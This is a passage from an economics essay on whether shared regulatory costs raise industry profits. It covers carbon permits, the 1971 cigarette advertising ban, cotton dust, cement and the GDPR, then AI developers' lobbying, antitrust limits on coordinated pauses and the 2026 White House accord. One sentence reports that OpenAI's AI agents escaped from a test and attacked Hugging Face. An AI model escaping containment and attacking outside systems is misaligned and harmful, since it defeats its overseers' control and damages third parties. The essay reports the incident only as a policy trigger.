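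Among 107 companies outside the power industry, which on average had more permits than they needed, each permit received was associated with a loss of €26.71 in market value. Among the 17 power companies, which on average had too few, each tonne emitted was associated with a gain of €7.65, which partly offset the fall in their revenue. But governments had allocated permits so closely in line with emissions that one explained over 95% of the variation in the other. For these companies, the data can't separate the effect of owning permits from the effect of emitting carbon.

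Other evidence supports the explanation based on product prices. Among companies in carbon-intensive industries, those with a larger share of their sales in Europe lost more. A company that sells mainly in Europe competes with others that also pay for carbon, so the carbon price pushes up the price of what it sells. The result was less precise without the power industry, and it was no longer statistically significant over a 30-day window.

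Every share in the study has the same three-day event window, so an unrelated event on those days could also explain the falls. Bushnell and colleagues looked for announcements affecting particular industries and note that oil prices didn't change dramatically. They also cite an earlier study by Veith, Werner and Zimmermann that covered the whole first phase of the scheme. That study also linked higher permit prices to higher share prices at regulated power companies, but it found no significant effect for clean producers outside the scheme, which should have gained from higher electricity prices.

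The case doesn't test Seade's condition on demand. In a competitive market, a company can gain from a common carbon price if it emits less than the producers that set the product price, whatever the curvature of demand. Bushnell and colleagues also cite simulations in which free permits for less than 20% of emissions would have fully compensated many industries. Governments gave them far more. An AI law has no such permits to give away, so only the effect on product prices could carry over. Among the power companies, that effect most helped those with the lowest carbon costs.

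### The ban on cigarette commercials

A 1970 law banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio from 2 January 1971. The ban is the closest parallel to restraining effort in an AI race. Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* reports that six companies had over 99% of the market. They competed mainly through advertising. If commercials only move smokers from one brand to another, the companies are competing for a prize of nearly fixed size.

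A ban restrains such a contest without raising anyone's costs. In the earlier fixed-prize race, a higher unit cost left each developer's profit unchanged at 6.25. A law limiting each developer to half its previous effort would raise that profit to 15.6, because each would still have a one-in-four chance of the prize but would spend half as much trying to win it.

In 1968, the stockbroker Smith, Barney estimated that a ban on broadcast advertising that year would have raised earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by over 60% at Liggett and Myers and at Lorillard. The companies' behaviour suggests that they saw the ban the same way. In 1969, the chairman of the Tobacco Institute's executive committee offered to end broadcast advertising by September 1970, provided that Congress exempted the companies from antitrust law. They needed a law because they couldn't safely agree among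 themselves to stop. According to Doron, they rejected the broadcasters' proposal to phase out the commercials over four years.

#### Advertising after the ban

The saving came at once. The industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, even though it bought more space in newspapers and magazines. What happened next is less clear. Doron reports that spending stayed well below its 1964–71 average for another five years. But Shi Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, finds that it passed its pre-ban level within five years. (Shi Qi's work is separate from the paper on AI release timing discussed earlier.)

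The two may have counted different things. Shi Qi used confidential company data that lawsuits against the tobacco industry had made public. Companies also moved towards coupons and payments to retailers, which had become the main form of marketing by the 1980s. A count of advertising space would miss this spending.

Shi Qi explains the recovery with a model in which the companies' advertising choices develop over time, because a simple one-period model can't produce a fall followed by a rise. In the 2013 published version, changes in the competition between companies account for 74% of the increase after the ban, and learning for the other 26%. If the companies learned to use the remaining media as they had used television, the ban saved them much less in the long run than it did in 1971.

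The same doubt applies to a later ban on outdoor cigarette advertising, which was part of a 1998 settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 states. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) predicted in *Tobacco Advertising* that the ban would probably not change advertising spending or smoking very much.

#### Profits and share prices

Economists disagree about whether the ban raised profits. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several measures of competition before and after the ban and concluded that it made the industry less competitive. Gallet (1999), in *The Effect of the 1971 Advertising Ban on Behavior*, found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, but had stimulated competition before it. Both results fit the view that cigarette advertising was a wasteful contest between companies, which the ban reduced.

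Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, estimated the waste directly from yearly data for 1963–2002 on the industry's sales and its use of labour, capital, materials, and broadcast, print and other marketing. For each year, they calculated the cheapest mix of these inputs that could have produced the same sales, judging by the industry's performance in other years. Before the ban, the industry bought far too much broadcast advertising, and the best amount for the industry as a whole was none. After the ban, the measured waste from a poor mix of inputs fell by about 89%, and total excess cost fell by about 48%.

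These are improvements in efficiency, and the researchers didn't measure profit. The improvements also include the effects of anything else that made cigarettes easier to sell after 1971. The companies had spent years building their brands on television and may still have been benefiting from that.

Bihari and Seldon (2006), however, estimated the companies' market power, their ability to keep prices above costs, over 1952–84 and found that the ban reduced it. Advertising can make brands seem more different from each other, which lets companies charge more. *Advertising bans* (Motta, 2011) shows theoretically that when advertising does this without attracting many new customers, a ban mainly lowers prices. The companies would then save on advertising but earn less on each packet.

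Studies of share prices haven't settled the question. Iwasaki and Tremblay report that a 1988 event study found a gain from the ban and that a 1991 study did not. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, repeated the analysis with more attention to how a law comes about, and his results also contradicted an earlier study. The law was under discussion for years and the industry had offered to stop advertising, so, unlike in the carbon market, investors did not get the news on a single day.

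#### The end of the anti-smoking commercials

Even if cigarette makers' profits rose after broadcast commercials ended, reduced advertising competition between brands may not have been the main reason. From 1968 to 1970, American broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials had to give anti-smoking messages free airtime, which Doron values at $50 million a year. That obligation ended when the commercials did.

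Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year while the anti-smoking messages were on air, compared with 1.6% a year over the whole period from 1964 to 1970. In the five years after the ban, total sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year. These figures aren't directly comparable, because total sales also grow with the population. But Saffer and Chaloupka also estimated that a later anti-smoking campaign, costing $1.5 billion over five years, could reduce tobacco use by about 2%. The ban therefore removed a threat to sales across the whole industry, while also limiting competition between cigarette companies.

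It probably also protected the six companies from new competitors. Doron argues that a new cigarette maker could hardly enter the market without national advertising. *The industry effects of information and regulation*, an event study of cigarette makers from 1950 to 1965, found that share returns recovered after earlier restrictions on health claims and on tar and nicotine figures in advertising, but that these restrictions favoured large firms over small ones.

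#### Where the parallel with AI fails

Much of an AI developer's spending improves its models, whereas cigarette commercials did nothing to improve cigarettes. A limit on that spending would therefore cost the AI industry the revenue that better models would have brought in, a loss the cigarette companies never risked.

The cigarette advertising ban also differs from most AI mandates, which add costs rather than prohibit an activity. The nearest equivalent in AI is a common limit on research, like the one in Gan's model. Such a limit would be harder to enforce because a developer can train a model in private, whereas anyone with a television could see whether a cigarette company was complying. If cigarette companies found other ways to compete within five years, AI developers under a limit on computing power could be expected to put more money into data, staff and better algorithms.

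### Cotton dust

In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a standard that requires cotton mills to protect their workers from dust that causes a serious lung disease. Much of the industry had to buy expensive new equipment to comply.

Maloney and McCormick argued in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982) that a rule like this can restrict an industry's output or keep out new producers, and that existing firms may gain more from the resulting scarcity than they pay to comply. They studied the share prices of textile companies and concluded that the producers had gained. Hughes, Magat and Ricks disputed that conclusion in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (1986), which also relied on share prices.

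Two event studies of the same rule can easily reach different results, because the results depend on which days the researchers count as news. The agency proposed the cotton-dust standard in 1976 and issued it in 1978, and the industry fought it in court until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. Suppose investors had expected a rule that would cost a company $10 a share, and the agency then announced one that would cost $6. The shares would rise by $4 that day, even though the rule left the company $6 a share worse off than having no rule. A study of that day alone would show a gain, while a study that also included the earlier days, when investors first came to fear the rule, would show a loss.

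Bushnell and colleagues mention the same weakness in event studies of political and legal decisions, where information may reach investors before the chosen date. They could be more confident about the carbon market because the permit price had been rising until the day of the leak. The cotton-dust case, the only one of the five that concerns a safety standard, therefore gives no firm evidence that a costly standard raised producers' profits.

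### Cement

Cement is heavy and expensive to transport, so a few plants usually supply each region. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act added environmental requirements for American cement plants, including requirements for building new ones.

Ryan, in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), estimated a model of when cement companies enter a regional market, expand or close. He compared the costs that best explained those decisions before and after the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. The main change was an increase in the sunk cost of entry, the money a new producer spends and can't recover if it leaves. With fewer new plants, existing producers faced less competition, and buyers paid more. Ryan estimated the total loss to cement producers and customers at between $810 million and $3.2 billion, before counting any benefit from cleaner air.

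Ryan found that existing producers gained more from facing fewer new competitors than they lost to compliance costs. A conventional estimate would have counted only the compliance costs and wrongly concluded that these producers lost overall. The mechanism is the same as in the earlier example, where a fixed cost kept a fifth firm out of a growing market. Bushnell and colleagues cite an earlier version of Ryan's work as an example of how restricting entry can raise revenue by more than it raises costs.

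The gain is estimated from a model rather than taken from company accounts. Because the estimate compares two periods, it also attributes to the amendments the effects of anything else that made cement plants harder to open after 1990, such as stronger local opposition. The closest comparison in AI is a licence that a new developer would need before training a large model and that established developers could obtain more easily.

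### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how companies handle personal data since May 2018. It applies to any company that serves people in Europe, and much of the work it requires costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

Chen, Frey and Presidente, in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), compared companies that were more and less exposed to European customers, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Exposure to the law was associated with an 8% fall in profits and a 2% fall in sales. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected, while profits at small ones fell by almost twice the average. The main alternative explanation is that something else hurt companies with European customers after 2018. The comparison accounts for this only if it affected similar companies outside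 Europe in the same way.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with tools for advertising and measuring visits. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with larger shares for Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared overall, but an effect remained among advertising suppliers, which regulators had watched most closely.

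A company can gain market share without earning more profit, particularly if the market has shrunk. The two studies are consistent with a fixed cost that hurts small firms more than large ones, but neither shows that the law raised large companies' profits.

### How often did every firm gain?

| Case | Who gained | Where the gain came from |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon market | Many power and industrial companies, judging by share prices | Higher product prices and free permits |
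| Cigarette commercials | Possibly all six large companies, but studies disagree | Less advertising, the end of anti-smoking messages and perhaps blocked entry |
| Cotton dust | Disputed | Scarcity, if there was a gain |
| Cement | Existing producers, in an estimated model | Blocked entry |
| GDPR | Nobody on average; large technology companies avoided most of the loss | Small suppliers lost business, at least at first |

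Whether every firm gained is open to dispute in all five cases. The cigarette ban comes closest to a clear gain for every firm, but it imposed a restraint rather than a cost. Existing power and cement firms probably gained, the power firms partly because they received free permits and the cement firms because no new competitors entered. No gain in the five cases came mainly from firms leaving the market, though small suppliers to websites lost customers.

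Five cases can't show how often common costs raise profits. The surprising results in several of them gave economists a reason to write about them, while a rule that lowered everyone's profits as expected would attract less interest. If anything, the list makes profitable regulation look more common than it is.

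## Why do some AI developers ask for binding rules while others oppose them?

The American cigarette companies offered to stop broadcast advertising if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar request for AI. He wanted developers to slow down together and suggested antitrust waivers so they could coordinate legally, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). A developer might make such a request because it expects every developer to profit. It might also want to burden its rivals, avoid stricter rules or prevent a disaster.

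### What the developers have asked for

OpenAI changed its position the most. In August 2025, it warned Governor Gavin Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer (OpenAI, 2025). It also lobbied against California's SB 53 that year, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A month later, the company asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity.

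On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reports, and endorsed four California bills (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Of these, SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Governor Newsom signed two of the four, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly concern assessors and auditors, so supporting them costs a developer little.

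Anthropic has sought regulation for longer. Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to the Senate in 2023, and the company supported SB 53. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on standards and speed, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

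On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law to put this into practice. It would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" and pacing. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the September essay and promised to admit evaluators too, but he saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects these replies and several hostile ones. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". A few days before the essay, Jensen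 Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most developers, had argued that AI labs stress danger to create demand for their security products.

Meta has been less supportive of a common slowdown. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that one wasn't necessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

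The industry has also spent money on both sides. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own groups that year to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

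### Four explanations for asking

Each possible motive predicts something different about the rules a developer should support and how it should behave without them.

| Why a developer might want a rule | Rules it should support | Its behaviour without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer's profit rises | Limits on research or releases that bind all strong competitors | It keeps racing unless the others slow down |
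| Rivals lose more than it does | Fixed costs, licences and thresholds low enough to catch small firms | It complies early, so the rule adds little to its own costs |
| The rule heads off stricter ones or a public backlash | Mild duties close to current practice, and one national standard | It changes position after accidents or elections |
| Its leaders care about safety for its own sake | Strict rules, including those that cost it the most | It accepts some losses alone |

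A developer can have several of these motives at once. Its chief executive may support a bill because he or she fears a disaster and also expects a slower race to be more profitable, while its lawyers may support the bill for a different reason.

#### Who would be exempt

Amodei says that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. A developer that mainly wanted to burden small rivals would instead oppose exemptions for them. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei adds that Anthropic objected to the exemption threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill, because it was lower than the $500 million in SB 53. He calls the SB 53 exemption complete, but it doesn't cover transparency reports. Lehane also wants national rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, and he opposes using them to restrict open-weight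 models.

Critics doubt that exemptions will protect challengers for long. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules OpenAI wants in California could become a "moat" if they eventually applied to more companies. OpenAI made a similar point when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

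*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, about 0.3% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $65 billion but 20% for one with $1 billion. A law requiring every developer to buy the same service would therefore seriously burden a mid-sized one.

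#### Rules a developer already follows

A developer that supports a rule exempting small firms may still want to burden its large rivals. It can gain from a rule that makes them take precautions it has already taken, even if the rule would have lowered everyone's profits had the developer not already taken them.

In the earlier Cournot market with linear demand, an extra cost of 10 per unit lowered the profit of each of three identical firms from 506 to 400. If only one firm has accepted that cost voluntarily, it earns 225 and its two rivals earn 625 each. If a mandate then imposes the same cost on the rivals, all three earn 400, so the firm that had already accepted it gains 175 and each rival loses 225.

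A company that takes precautions out of conviction also gains a commercial reason to support a law requiring them, and its lobbying looks the same whether it acts from conviction or for profit. OpenAI may be in this position. It said that strengthening its security after the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and then asked California to require similar work from its competitors.

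#### When developers changed their minds

OpenAI reversed its position within weeks of the attack, as one would expect from a company trying to limit a backlash. But Lehane says OpenAI reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. That would also make sense for a company concerned only with profit, because developers have more to gain from common restraint if they discover that their models are more dangerous than they thought.

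Anthropic's support is harder to attribute to public pressure, because Amodei asked for testing and audits three years before the 2026 incidents. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged instead that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one journalist's impression, but it fits the company's record. Even so, their sincerity would not show whether they expect safety rules to cost Anthropic money.

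#### Audits and speed limits

OpenAI says it supported Illinois's audit law and audit requirements in a Massachusetts bill. Such support is hard to explain as an attempt to raise every developer's profit, because an annual audit is mostly a fixed cost, which lowers every developer's profit unless it leaves them with fewer competitors. OpenAI could still gain if audits reassured customers or prevented a stricter law.

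A limit on how fast AI models improve could raise every developer's profit, because it would slow the race between them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law under which advanced models could not improve their own capabilities autonomously for 60 to 90 days, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Such a limit would restrict the most advanced developers most, including Anthropic, so it seems a poor way to burden weaker rivals. But it could still protect a leader's position if those rivals came under the same limit as soon as they caught up.

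Anthropic has accepted part of this restraint on its own. After training a new model, it will wait 14 days before using the results to improve future ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to require. The company also postponed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by six weeks to January 2027.

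These steps are limited evidence of conviction because they may cost little. At a discount rate of 10% a year, earning a model's income six weeks later lowers its value by only about 1% if no rival takes its customers in the meantime. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November. A company that wants to slow down but can't afford to do so alone would behave the same way whether it wanted to protect the public or its profits.

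#### Who objects

If a common slowdown raised every developer's profit, Meta should want one too. Its reluctance suggests that it either expects to gain less than the leaders or doubts the danger. A developer that is behind has reason to dislike a rule that might keep it from overtaking the leaders. Gomez's objection is consistent with this, although rules limited to the frontier might exempt Cohere, which would then probably gain customers.

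Huang's criticism is weaker evidence of the labs' motives. In the earlier races, developers bought less when their costs rose, so a chip supplier can expect to lose from a slower race whether or not developers gain.

Share prices could help distinguish between the explanations. News of a likely speed limit should raise the value of every covered developer if all of them gain, but lower the rivals' value if the rule mainly hurts them. Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November, rose by 5% on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to Actualno. One company's share price on one day can't show which explanation is right, particularly after a volatile first week of trading. Google and Meta have large businesses besides AI models, so their share prices would show the effect less clearly.

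The evidence is therefore strongest against the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI mainly want to burden start-ups. It doesn't settle whether they support slowing down out of concern for the public or because they expect it to make the race more profitable, since either motive would lead them to ask for a limit that binds everyone.

### Why developers don't simply slow down

In a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks argues that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly in frontier AI and could slow down without anyone's permission. He adds that they have commercial reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to large claims and customers prefer reliable models.

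He is right that some restraint is worth its cost to a developer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training on its latest model for a little over two weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But even two developers can race too hard, as they did in the first example. Once the gains from reliability are used up, a developer that slows down further loses customers to one that doesn't.

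In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A developer with a large lead loses few customers by pausing, but without that lead it can fall behind its competitors.

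By June, Anthropic was saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wants. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the same competitive pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research.

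These statements show that developers consider unilateral restraint costly, but not that joint restraint would be profitable. Developers who feared a disaster might want joint restraint even at a loss.

### What antitrust law allows

Developers could agree to slow down together, but the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat price-fixing and agreements to limit output as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause as a limit on output, since the developers would be agreeing not to build or release products.

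The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and others pause similar work. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the developers carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend than a formal contract between them, although one developer's failed test would still hold back the others.

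A pause is more likely to last if developers commit to it, check on each other and penalise anyone who breaks it. But these steps also make it easier to prove an illegal agreement. Developers that lost in court could owe three times the damage they caused. If the federal government chose not to act, state attorneys general and private companies could still sue.

Safety may not be an adequate defence, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient towards AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people outside any transaction.

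Judges may have reason to be suspicious of a pause that raises developers' profits. In the earlier Cournot market where a common cost raised profits, customers lost three times as much as the firms gained. A pause that raised profits this way would have the same effect as a cartel. If profits instead rose because a disaster became less likely, the public could gain too, but a court might find it hard to tell how much of the increase in profits came from each source.

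A statute would avoid most of the antitrust risk of a private agreement, because obeying a legal duty isn't a conspiracy. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for a statute, even one that would restrict competition. Developers can therefore ask Congress for a limit that they couldn't safely agree on among themselves.

### Guidance, exemptions and supervised standards

According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), Anthropic asked regulators for clearer antitrust guidance as early as 2024. Instead, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors that December. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines.

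*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests new guidelines under which federal officials would judge good-faith safety work by the rule of reason. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. They would learn from either step how federal officials see the law, but they could still face private lawsuits.

Congress could offer firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already places many joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't protect an agreement to pause. Felstead proposes extending it to temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, under a transparent process that officials can review. He also suggests an exemption for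 sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law about cyber threats. That exemption would help developers learn from each other's accidents, but it wouldn't let them agree to slow down.

The law firm Holland & Knight agrees in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the existing protections are only partial. It warns that developers would also have to consider trade secrets, foreign regulation and their duties to shareholders.

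Hassabis prefers a form of supervised self-regulation. Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would write testing methods and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests. Shared tests limit competition much less than a shared pause, so they should be easier to defend in court. But they would do little to slow the race unless a failed test also stopped development.

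Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether the antitrust waiver Amodei requested would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Their concern is reasonable, since a broad waiver could also cover agreements on prices or customers. A law with published limits would give developers less freedom to choose terms that suit them.

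### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026).

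The accord doesn't limit anyone's research, so it probably carries little antitrust risk, but it also gives developers no reason to expect their rivals to slow down. A voluntary slowdown would be easier to sustain if the accord's auditors let developers see how far their rivals had progressed. An auditor who reported only to the company's own board would not have that effect.

A law can make breaking a limit unprofitable. In the two-developer example, if both developers promise to keep their programmes small, each earns $6 billion, but either could earn $8 billion by breaking its promise. A penalty would prevent this only if its expected cost to the developer exceeded $2 billion, so if regulators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. The largest fine under the three state laws described earlier is $3 million, so a limit on research would need far heavier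 penalties or the power to stop a training run.

A law that sets binding rules for AI developers has become more likely since the midterm elections, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and can veto a bill, and Congress could override his veto only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber.
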